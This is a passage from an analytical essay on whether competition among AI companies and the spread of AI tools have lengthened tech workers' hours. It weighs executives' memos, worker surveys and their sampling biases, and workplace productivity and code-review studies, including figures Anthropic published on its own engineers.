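In an April 2026 memo to staff at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, Brin wrote that "every Gemini engineer must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The Information described the memo, and The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* relayed the quotation. Google said it was seeing "enthusiastic adoption" of the tools. That may be true, since people can come to like a tool their employer makes them use.

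At Google, the pressure to use AI tools came directly from the race. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were anxious about Anthropic's lead in AI coding. Engineers who use their company's own agents every day find faults, and fixing them gives the company a better product to sell.

The quoted order set no output target and no penalty, so it did not require the doubled workload an Amazon engineer described. It makes such accounts more plausible, but it can't confirm what managers at Amazon or Microsoft told their own staff.

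Meta came closer to measuring individuals when it set targets for AI use. It also told employees that it would track keystrokes and mouse clicks on their work devices, with the stated purpose of training AI agents, according to Business Today (2026). The tracking isn't evidence that Meta grades people on how much AI they use, though an employee who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs may still suspect that it does.

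Demands for speed don't always lead to an earlier release. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reports that in April, at a town hall with hundreds of employees, Brin urged DeepMind to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because the model lagged behind rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding. A delay alone doesn't prove that a company is being cautious, since competition can also lead it to hold back a weak model.

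### Promises of a shorter week

OpenAI proposed a four-day week in a 13-page policy paper published in April 2026. The paper recommends incentives for employers and unions to try a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains* quotes the conditions, which press summaries tend to omit. The trials would run for a limited time and keep output constant, and employers would then convert the hours saved into a permanently shorter week or paid time off.

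OpenAI promised its own staff nothing in that passage, though critics could accuse it of hypocrisy for recommending shorter weeks to others while its own staff work long ones. On the web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Fortune (2026) found that many readers doubted the company's motives.

Altman himself sounded less hopeful in July. He said on a podcast that technology never delivers the promised "four-hour work week" and that he didn't expect AI to change that. He also predicted that people would be "much busier" than they expected. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, overstates this as a claim that AI will never shorten the working week, although Altman was talking about a four-hour week, which is much more extreme than a four-day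 one. Altman's forecast is compatible with the policy paper, since incentives for shorter weeks make most sense if employers would not offer them on their own.

TechSpot also attributes to Google a prediction that AI could make a four-day week possible. The prediction came from one engineering director, who in 2022 expected it to happen by 2025. His forecast was wrong, but it did not commit Google to anything.

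Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, rejected extra time off more directly. At an internal question session in July 2026, an employee asked whether the gains from AI meant Meta could bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled scheme that gave staff a few extra days off. "Stop asking about Meta Days. It's very dumb," Bosworth replied. This account comes from three people on the call and was published on 8 August in The Next Web's *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (2026). Bosworth hoped people would use the time they saved to build "even more and cooler stuff" for users. He later apologised for being too hard on the employee and acknowledged that the question might have been a joke.

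OpenAI's proposal and Bosworth's answer are two ways to use the time AI saves. Suppose that AI lets a programmer finish 40 hours of work in 32. OpenAI's plan would give her Friday off with the same output as before, while Bosworth's would have her work on Friday and produce 25% more. Her hours wouldn't rise under his plan, but she would have more code to check and more projects to keep track of. Bosworth argued that Meta has billions of users who benefit from each improvement. He also has a personal stake, because he could earn up to $921 million from stock options if Meta reaches a valuation of $9 trillion by 2031.

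Meta gives staff four weeks off plus public holidays, and it replaced Meta Days with two "choice days". Bosworth was refusing to add to that time off. His answer supports the workers' claim that employers turn the time saved into more work, though it only shows what one senior executive wants.

### The executives' case for speed

In the 2025 memo, Brin predicted that AGI would come when AI improves itself, so he ranked coding above everything else. His case for urgency rests on this prediction. If AI speeds up the building of its successors, a small lag becomes more serious. A company three months behind its rival is half a model behind when a new model takes six months to build, but a full model behind when AI cuts that time to three months. On this view, extra effort matters most during a brief window, and people can rest afterwards.

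But the window keeps getting longer. Brin announced the final race in February 2025 and was still telling people to go faster fourteen months later. People can work 60-hour weeks for a month or two and recover, but fourteen months of them is simply a longer working week. OpenAI's code red fits the argument better because it had a planned end. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) described it as an eight-week effort about two weeks after it began.

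Executives can also argue that falling behind would lead to job losses. Keegan reports in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that OpenAI had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion by the time of the code red. The company needs income from ChatGPT to help pay for them, so staff could lose their jobs if users left. Altman seems to have taken the danger seriously, since he postponed advertising, which would have brought in money. But keeping up doesn't reliably protect jobs. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, in a year when it planned to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure.

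Another defence, which some researchers make themselves, is that the workers are well paid and choose the work freely. Chen's promise to review pay shows that people with an offer from Meta could bargain, but an ordinary engineer has less power to refuse what a founder calls the "sweet spot".

The safety argument for speed is that a careful company has to keep up. A company that falls behind can't study the most capable models, and governments and rivals have less reason to listen to it. Anthropic has long argued along these lines. If it is right, long hours at a careful company could make everyone safer, because less careful companies would otherwise set the pace. The argument supports staying near the front, but it doesn't justify any particular shortcut. It also holds only if the company sometimes gives up part of its lead for caution, as Anthropic says it did when it delayed training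 a model in 2026. In his 2025 memo, Brin wrote about winning and did not make the safety argument.

### Which complaints the documents support

Admissions of fault deserve more weight than plans or slogans, because executives have little reason to invent them. *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Admits the Company's AI Reorg Was 'Atrocious'* (2026) quotes a June 2026 memo that Wired obtained, in which Bosworth wrote that rapid changes in strategy had "left entire teams in the lurch" and that Meta had undermined its staff's trust that it would value their expertise. He blamed cycles of hiring and job cuts as well as the shift to AI.

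| Workers' complaint | Relevant statement by management | How far it supports the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Long weeks at Google | Brin's 2025 memo, leaked in full | Brin wanted about 60 hours, but he warned against working far more |
| Crisis meetings at OpenAI | Altman's 2025 memo, leaked in part | Altman set up daily calls and named rivals as the reason |
| Compulsory transfers at Meta | Saba's and Gale's 2026 memos, leaked | Confirmed for spring 2026 |
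| Teams left short of people at Meta | Bosworth's June 2026 memo, leaked | Bosworth admitted that teams suffered, from several causes |
| More work instead of time off | Bosworth's July 2026 remarks, relayed by three people on the call | Confirmed as his expectation, not as a measured result |
| A rushed GPT-5.2 | Simo's public statements | She denied it; the reports of an earlier date rest on unnamed sources |

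The 90-hour weeks are missing from the table because none of these executives asked for them. The workers' accounts could still be true, since a manager can get 90-hour weeks without putting a number in writing by setting an impossible deadline and letting the team decide how long to work.

Leaked memos probably also make executives look harsher than their everyday instructions would. Employees who leak risk their jobs, and Meta fired about 20 people for leaking in early 2025, according to The Verge. Employees are more likely to take that risk over a memo that shocks them than over one that tells a tired team to go home.

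## What surveys of technology workers found

Surveys come closer than interviews or leaked memos to showing how common long hours and exhaustion are, because they count answers from hundreds or thousands of people. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly found more work and more exhaustion, alongside a good deal of enthusiasm for AI. The reliability of the counts depends on who chose to answer and exactly what the organisers asked.

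### More work, or about the same

In July and August 2026, Web Summit, a company that runs technology conferences, surveyed 1,455 founders, investors, engineers and creators from its own community. Constantin (2026), in *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds*, reports that 59% said AI had increased their workload, 20% said it had fallen and 20% saw little change. "AI speeds up production, raising expectations about how much we can deliver," one European engineer wrote, adding that there was often too little time to review the output.

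Founders reported more work almost as often as engineering and product staff (63% against 64%). Founders have no manager to raise their targets, so employers' demands can't explain all of the increase. Some of it may come from customers or competitors, and some from people taking on projects they would not have attempted without AI.

AI's effect on workload is milder outside the technology industry. ResumeTemplates, a careers website, surveyed 1,250 US workers in corporate jobs who spend much of their time at a computer. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Can AI actually lead to a heavier workload?*, 31% said their workload had increased since their company introduced AI, and 16% said it had decreased. Of those with more work, 43% said it had at least doubled, or about 13% of all respondents.

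The two surveys' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Among people who reported any change in workload, about three quarters of Web Summit's respondents and two thirds of the corporate workers said they had more to do. The surveys differed more in how many people noticed a change at all. About half of the corporate workers reported neither an increase nor a decrease. Half of them also used AI less than once a day, so many had little reason to notice a change.

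ResumeTemplates asked what had happened since AI arrived, so the answers don't necessarily show what AI caused. If a company buys an AI assistant in March and lays off a third of a team in April, the people who remain could truthfully say that their workload has grown since the company introduced AI, even if the assistant saves them time. Julia Toothacre, the website's chief career strategist, similarly noted that many teams have fewer people after years of layoffs. Web Summit's respondents did blame AI, but to be sure, they would need to know how busy they would have been without it.

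### Stress, and who chose to answer

TechEquity, a research and advocacy nonprofit in Oakland, California, and What We Will, a worker-led organisation, published a report on AI and tech jobs in December 2026. They surveyed 373 self-described tech workers across the US, both employed and unemployed. KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers 'Anxious and Overworked,' New Report Says* reports that 78% said AI had increased stress at work. Of those with jobs, 64% said AI had "significantly" changed their workplace and 76% were concerned about its effect on job security. Most respondents also reported a heavier workload, according to *Les pros de la Tech affirment que l'IA est synonyme de plus* on the French site Developpez.com.

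KQED does not give the wording of the question about stress, but the survey invitation is public. On its online form, What We Will said that it had formed in response to mass layoffs and that the answers "could support pro-labor legislative campaigns". It also invited people to describe their concerns and the support they needed. This is a reasonable way to find people who want help, but they may not be typical of tech workers, so it works poorly as a sample. As with press interviews, contented workers have less reason to respond, and people who oppose the campaigns may decline to take part.

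If TechEquity had picked its 373 respondents at random and all of them had answered, the margin of error on the 78% figure would be about 4 percentage points. That margin includes random sampling error but not the effect of self-selection, which could easily be larger.

Suppose 1,000 tech workers see the invitation, and AI has increased stress for 640 of them. If half of those 640 answer but only a quarter of the others do, there will be 320 answers from the first group and 90 from the second. Then 78% of the answers will report more stress, although the true share is 64%.

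The same correction works for any degree of bias. If *p* is the true share of stressed workers, and they are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, then their share of the respondents is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.78 and solving for *p* gives *p* = 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22*k*).

| How much likelier stressed workers were to answer | True share consistent with a result of 78% |
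|---|---|
| Equally likely | 78% |
| Twice as likely | 0.78 / 1.22, or about 64% |
| Three times as likely | 0.78 / 1.44, or about 54% |

The true share of tech workers who find AI stressful would be below half only if stressed workers were more than three and a half times as likely to answer as the others. A bias that large is possible with an invitation like this one, though nobody has measured it. The survey is decent evidence that many tech workers find AI stressful, but it isn't precise enough to tell whether the share is half or three quarters.

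Self-selection can also make workers look happier than they are. When 7,258 web developers were surveyed about AI, the organisers warned that such a questionnaire is more likely to attract people who already use and care about AI, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. People who avoid AI may skip the questionnaire, and those with the heaviest workloads are unlikely to answer any survey.

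### A year of rising burnout

The largest survey to measure burnout directly is reported in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (2026), by Noam Segal, a researcher who has worked at Airbnb and Meta, and Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter on building products. It found that the share of respondents with significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7% in about a year. Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese version of Segal's podcast interview, gives the later figure as 54.7%. The 55.7% figure is almost certainly right, because it appears in the original write-up, and the interview's page, Lenny's Podcast's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026), describes a jump of 11 points.

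"Significant" covers everyone who called themselves moderately, very or completely burned out. Of the respondents, 26.2% chose one of the two stronger answers and 29.5% chose "moderately", so the majority in the headline depends on including the moderate group. A person can be moderately burned out after a bad month. Respondents rated themselves, without a clinician's assessment.

About 6,000 people answered the survey in 2026, according to ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6,000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026). *How tech workers really feel about work right now* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2025) reported more than 8,200 responses from the newsletter's readers in 2025. Readers of a newsletter about products and careers don't represent the whole industry, and probably include too many product managers. But with samples this large, chance alone would very rarely produce an 11-point rise.

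The rise is also more robust to self-selection than either year's figure, because a steady bias mostly cancels out in a comparison over time. If burned-out readers were twice as likely as others to answer in both years, the true rates would be about 29% and 39%, much lower than the published ones but still 10 points apart. A growing bias could account for the whole increase if burned-out readers' likelihood of answering, relative to other readers', had risen to about 1.6 times its 2025 level. The number of answers did fall by about a quarter, and the people who dropped out may have been the contented ones.

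If the increase in burnout is real, AI is only one possible cause. Burnout was more closely linked to the quality of a person's manager than to their role, the size of their company or their feelings about AI. But bad managers can't easily explain the increase, because respondents rated their managers about as highly as in the previous year. Managers could still pass on pressure from above, and exhausted employees may judge their managers more harshly.

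Fear of layoffs is another possible explanation. In 2026, 41.2% of respondents were at least moderately worried about losing their job within a year. Yet only 22% picked "losing my job to AI" as a worry about AI's effect on their careers, while 51% feared having to do more for the same pay and 46% feared getting trapped at an unsustainable pace. These answers fit the Amazon engineer's story of a team that had to double its output. But they are fears, and some of the people who reported them may never have been given a higher target.

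At least 12% of respondents said they resented feeling pressured to use AI. One director of product complained that "all we hear is 'Use AI or you will lose your job'". Gallup found that US tech workers who used AI at least monthly had about a 6% predicted probability of being laid off, against 18% for those who used it less, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026). This doesn't prove that using AI protects workers from layoffs, because employers may have cut more jobs in roles where AI is of little use, for unrelated reasons.

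### Whether building AI makes the difference

In the 2025 survey by Segal and Rachitsky, people working on emerging technology such as AI were moderately less burned out than other tech workers, while those in hardware and infrastructure were the most burned out. This rough comparison suggests that building AI is not itself a major cause of burnout.

Constantin reports that Web Summit's survey found a slight difference in the other direction: 70% of respondents in AI and machine-learning infrastructure said AI had increased their workload, compared with 68% in business software and 67% in hardware and connected devices. These differences are too small to mean much in a sample of this size, and a heavier workload does not always lead to burnout.

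Together, these results are evidence against the idea that AI work is unusually exhausting. They fit better with causes that affect the whole industry, such as layoffs and pressure to use AI tools, but the test is too imprecise to rule out the AI race as a cause.

One problem is that the emerging technology group, which was less burned out, probably included people who had nothing to do with AI, since AI is only one example of emerging technology. And some of the people who keep AI companies' chips and servers running may have counted as infrastructure staff, the most burned-out group.

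A bigger problem is that most people who work on AI probably don't work for a frontier AI company. They might build a fraud detector for a bank or a scheduling system for a hospital, with no rival model to beat. Suppose that 5% of all AI staff work at frontier companies and that 80% of them are burned out, compared with 45% of everyone else. The rate for all AI staff would be less than 47%, so a crisis at OpenAI or Anthropic would hardly show up in a survey of this kind.

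The race also affects the comparison group. If complaints like Amin Shali's about Google are widespread, competition raises burnout among both AI staff and other tech workers, so comparing the two groups hides the effect. High pay and interesting problems may also offset some of the strain on AI staff, and those who burn out may leave AI work, so a survey would no longer count them in that group. A clearer test would follow the same people as they moved into and out of frontier companies.

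### Workers who feel more capable

Many respondents like working with AI, including some who are tired. In the 2026 survey, Segal and Rachitsky asked, "How has working with AI shifted how you see yourself as a professional?" The most common answer, chosen by 49.0%, was "Amplified (I can do more, and better)". On other questions, 82% said AI was making them at least moderately better at their job, and 42.6% said they enjoyed their work very much or extremely.

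In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, respondents who felt amplified by AI outnumbered those who felt destabilised or diminished, who made up 18.9%, by more than two to one. Another 27.4% said their role was changing shape in a way that was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, and 3.2% said their view of themselves had not changed. Segal and Rachitsky count both of these groups in the half of the workforce that they say AI has shaken, so their description is bleaker than their figures.

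Web Summit's respondents were fairly positive too, with 55% saying that AI sharpened their thinking, though engineers were the most doubtful. Among the corporate workers in the ResumeTemplates survey, 53% liked or loved AI and 59% said it had increased the pressure to perform at a higher level, so at least 12% said both.

Segal and Rachitsky found the same mixture within individuals. When respondents could choose any number of emotions about AI, 77% picked at least one positive and one negative. One person wrote, "I can do more, faster, but not better." People are poor judges of their own output, so the 82% who feel better at their jobs may be right about their speed but wrong about the quality of their work.

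Workers' online reviews are more negative than their survey answers. Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, found that 53% of the reviews mentioning AI in 2026 described it negatively and 43% positively, down from 81% positive in 2019. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, notes that directors and more senior staff were the most positive, and that software engineers also leaned positive. He argues that people like AI at work when they can decide how to use it. That would help explain why founders are so positive in the surveys, although founders differ from employees in many other ways, such as owning the company.

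Glassdoor also sorted the complaints by type. Fear of replacement made up 20% of them, resentment at having to use AI tools 14%, and the belief that a company was neglecting its core business for AI 13%. The last type is similar to Shali's complaint about Google. But Glassdoor's reviewers work for all kinds of employers, and many of these complaints would exist without competition among AI companies.

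### What the organisers did not ask

The surveys differ so much in whom they reached and what they measured that averaging their results would be meaningless.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechEquity and What We Will, December 2026 | 373 self-identified tech workers | AI's effect on stress at work | 78% reported more stress |
| Segal and Rachitsky, July 2026 | About 6,000 tech workers, probably many of them newsletter readers | Respondents' own level of burnout | 55.7% at least moderately burned out |
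| Web Summit, October 2026 | 1,455 people from its own community | AI's effect on workload | 59% reported more, 20% less |
| ResumeTemplates | 1,250 US corporate workers who use computers heavily | Change in workload since the employer introduced AI | 31% reported more, 16% less |

In both samples, when people could report either more work or less, clearly more of them reported more. This supports workers who say employers have not used faster tools to give them more free time. It is much weaker evidence about the AI race, because the questions were about AI at work, not competition between the companies that make it.

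The distinction could reverse an answer. Imagine an engineer at a frontier company who uses an AI coding tool that saves her ten hours a week. A rival then launches a better model, and her manager asks her to work twenty extra hours to catch up. If Web Summit asked whether AI had increased her workload, she might think of the tool and answer that her workload had fallen. She would count as someone AI had helped, even though the race had made her job much harder that week.

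General surveys also include too few people from frontier AI companies to report their answers separately. If 10,000 people in a tech workforce of 5 million worked at those companies, a random sample of 6,000 tech workers would include about 12 of them. A useful survey would have to recruit directly from the companies and ask how many hours people actually worked, both in ordinary weeks and in the weeks before a launch. The companies could do this most easily because they have full staff lists, but employees would need good reason to believe that their managers could not trace the answers.

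## What studies of daily work measured

Survey respondents often said that AI made them faster and also gave them more to do. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. The length of a working week depends on how many tasks a person takes on, how long each takes to do, and how long the result takes to check:

weekly hours = number of tasks × (doing time + checking time)

Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks a week at 4 hours each, so she works 40 hours. An AI tool then cuts the work on each task to 2 hours, but she needs another half hour per task to check for the tool's mistakes. The same 10 tasks would now take 25 hours. If she takes on 18 tasks instead, she works 45 hours, five more than before, even though the tool saves her an hour and a half on each task.

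| Tasks a week | Doing time per task | Checking time per task | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, without AI | 4 hours | none | 40 |
| 10, with AI | 2 hours | half an hour | 25 |
| 16, with AI | 2 hours | half an hour | 40 |
| 18, with AI | 2 hours | half an hour | 45 |
| 20, with AI | 2 hours | half an hour | 50 |

A manager could easily set the target of 20 tasks by mistake. He hears that a tool halves the time a task takes and asks for twice as many. They would fit into 40 hours if nobody had to check anything, but the checking adds ten hours.

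Sometimes a colleague does the checking. If a colleague checks the programmer's 18 tasks, the programmer works only 36 hours, but the colleague works nine extra hours. A researcher who followed only the programmer would conclude that AI had shortened the week.

### How much faster the tasks became

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on how long tasks take with AI. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

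The trial used tools from the first half of 2025. Much better ones have since replaced them, so the slowdown it measured no longer applies. But the gap between how fast participants thought they worked and their measured speed is still a reason for caution about any study in which people estimate their own speed.

METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a new one in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including 10 from the original group. AI now seemed to cut task time by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the newcomers, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI but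 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true time saving was probably larger.

Even a precise figure for time saved per task would not show how many tasks people do. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. A likely reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that are now quick to do but don't matter much. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of her data that she would never have bothered to build by hand. She does each task quickly but does more of them, so she may not save any time.

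These are self-reports from volunteers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains in value.

### Extra tasks, chosen and ordered

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's business school, studied how people come to take on more tasks and published early results in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. They did the research at a US technology company with about 200 employees between April and December 2025, according to heise online's *Study*. Ye was regularly on site for those eight months. She told Counts, who interviewed her for the school, that she attended meetings, watched how people moved between tasks and conducted more than 40 interviews. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that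 the interviews covered engineering, product, design, research and operations.

Work at the company grew in three ways. People's roles widened because AI let them attempt tasks they lacked the skills for. ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* describes product managers who wrote code and researchers who took on engineering work. Work also spread into breaks, as employees sent AI requests over lunch, before a meeting or in the evening when an idea came to them. And they did several things at once, such as reviewing code or sitting in a meeting while one or more AI agents worked in the background.

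The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees often did more "without being asked to do so", and many enjoyed it at first. But Ye told Counts that the extra effort can gradually become the expected standard. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that seeing colleagues do more also put pressure on people. Some engineers also had extra work because they had to review code that product managers and others had chosen to write with AI.

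Ye could watch people change tasks and run several AI processes at once. She presumably learned about the evening work from interviews, in which people also said they felt busier and less able to disconnect. The warnings about burnout, poorer judgement and staff leaving are predictions about what happens if the pattern continues. Ranganathan and Ye also had no similar company without AI for comparison, so they can't tell how much busier these employees would have become anyway, for example if the 200-person firm was winning customers.

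*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the company's shared software. The company gave the researchers records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

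The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Output changed little when the order went out, but each developer's output rose when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers compared developers with their own past and with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. By their cautious estimate, AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and the rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes that they could not separate.

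The developers also worked a little more. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. So the tools did save time on each task, and the company used that time to get more code. The developers' average working month did not get shorter, which is what the workers at Amazon and Meta said would happen.

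### More code to check

Someone other than the author normally reads a code change before it is merged. Suppose each member of a ten-person team writes five changes a week and a colleague needs half an hour to review each one. The team spends 25 hours a week on reviews, or two and a half hours per person. If AI doubles the number of changes, each person needs five hours a week for reviews. The team can work longer, read less carefully, let changes wait or leave some of the checking to AI.

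The company with the doubled target relied mostly on AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, although the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

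He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, or in fixes after merging. This is evidence against the fear that thinner review quickly leads to broken software. But it can't rule out slower damage, such as a security hole that nobody has found yet or a system that no employee fully understands.

At other companies, changes waited longer. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, a paper from 2026, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing programmers' work. The median change spent more than five times as long in review when companies' use of AI was highest as when it was lowest, and 31.3% more changes were merged without any review. Faros has a commercial interest in worrying managers, and other things may have changed between the two periods, but a shortage of reviewers would produce both results.

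AI-written code may also take more effort to review. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on code written by people. Having AI do the review is only a partial remedy, since *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports no sign that this eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. The study's interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI review because they are already overloaded, so simply comparing them with teams that don't use it may make the tools look less helpful than they are.

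Programmers describe the same burden in their own words. For *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues collected written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Technostress is the strain of using and adapting to a technology. When asked how AI had made their work harder, 59 described additional work or greater demands, and 63 said that software had become harder to understand, control or maintain. Many gave both answers.

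One participant said that reviewing AI code with hidden errors "took longer than writing the feature from scratch". Some Amazon employees made a similar complaint. Another participant, who had more tasks to do, wrote, "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster".

The counts are a poor guide to how common these problems are. The question invited people to describe a bad experience, if they had had one, and 102 of the 121 respondents came through a recruitment website. Even so, 13 reported no difficulty, and some of them said AI had made their work easier. de Souza Santos and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't claim that the results represent the profession.

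### Anthropic's figures on its own engineers

None of the studies so far took place at a company known to be building frontier models, but Anthropic has published figures on its own staff. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, up from only a few per cent before February 2025, and that engineers add eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before AI agents began to write and run code, so the tools are very likely the main reason for the increase.

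Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. In March 2026, it polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as they would have without AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that people overestimate such gains.

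Some of the new code was work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. This may be a very good use of AI, but it saved the engineer no time, because he or she would not have spent four years on the fixes.

Favaro and Clark write that at Anthropic, too, human code review "has become a new bottleneck". They explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it. Even if AI wrote her code instantly, she would still need 10 hours to review the same output, so she could become at most four times as productive. To produce eight times as much and review it all as carefully as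 before, she would need 80 hours a week for reviewing alone.

An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it is merged. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. That is impressive because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but people or other safeguards would still have had to catch the rest.

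One employee quoted in the post had not written any code for about five months. Another missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". A third described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This suggests that an engineer can produce a lot and still lose track of the work, which would make careful checking harder.

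None of the published remarks mentions long hours, but this is little evidence of how long people worked, because Anthropic chose the remarks from internal discussions for a post about the speed of AI development. The post also gives no figures on hours, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 90-hour weeks that staff described to the BBC.

Anthropic had two commercial reasons to publicise large gains: it sells Claude to programmers, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when the post appeared (Fortune, 2026). According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in the post alongside sincere beliefs. The admission about review is more credible than the headline figures because it does little to help Anthropic sell either.

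Some outside evidence suggests that output has also risen at OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those estimates, so they are rough. They also don't measure how many hours the contributor worked that day, which could have been six or sixteen.

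### Longer days among AI users

ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors what employees do on their computers, has the largest dataset on the length of the workday. It compared AI users with non-users among 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used AI, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users. These figures measure the span of the workday, which can include breaks, so they overstate the time people actually worked.

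ActivTrak's own release, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, gives the largest difference in its title. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI in at least five sessions, did 18 minutes more work outside normal hours than non-users. Their periods of uninterrupted work averaged 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 for light users.

The results for light users are the best reason to doubt that AI caused the longer days. These users spent less than ten minutes a day on AI, yet their days were at least 48 minutes longer than those of non-users. So little use seems unlikely to create that much extra work. More likely, people who already have long days or demanding jobs are quicker to try AI. Tech Times UK also notes this possibility.

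The difference has grown quickly from the 8 minutes that ActivTrak (2025) reported in March 2025. Heavier use of AI could have widened it, but so could a change in the group of non-users, who may increasingly be people with part-time jobs or little computer work as the tools spread. The same release reported that the average workday had become 36 minutes shorter while AI use was rising fast, so AI doesn't always bring longer days.

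A better test compares the same people before and after they start using AI. ActivTrak did this for 10,584 users in a March 2026 report, looking at the 180 days before and after. Time spent on email doubled, and the average period of focused work became 9% shorter, according to Fortune (2026). This method controls for differences between people, such as a preference for long days, but not for other changes that arrive at the same time as AI, such as a promotion or layoffs.

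ActivTrak has a stake in these results because it sells employers a way to measure the effects of AI on their staff. A finding that AI has hidden drawbacks gives employers a reason to buy it. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't easily test other explanations because the data belong to the company.

Two large surveys had more positive results. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) used a representative survey of Korean workers and found that AI reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers spent most of the saved time on leisure during working hours, and those who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. In the United States, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of workers say AI saves them at least an hour a week, but 9% of workers account for more than half of all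 the hours saved.

So faster tools don't have to bring more tasks. Whether they do probably depends largely on who controls the time they save. An office worker whose boss doesn't know how long a report takes can finish early and rest, but a programmer whose manager counts merged changes every month has much less freedom to do that.

### Tools, targets and rivals

There is now strong evidence that AI tools raise output, at least for programmers, but weaker evidence that they lengthen the working week. Ye saw how this can happen but had no comparison company, and ActivTrak compared large groups that probably differed from the start. At the company with the doubled target, the extra active days and evening work could be due to the tools, the target or both. It seems likely that AI adds to people's hours where employers expect more output or colleagues compete to do more, and that the effect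 is usually modest.

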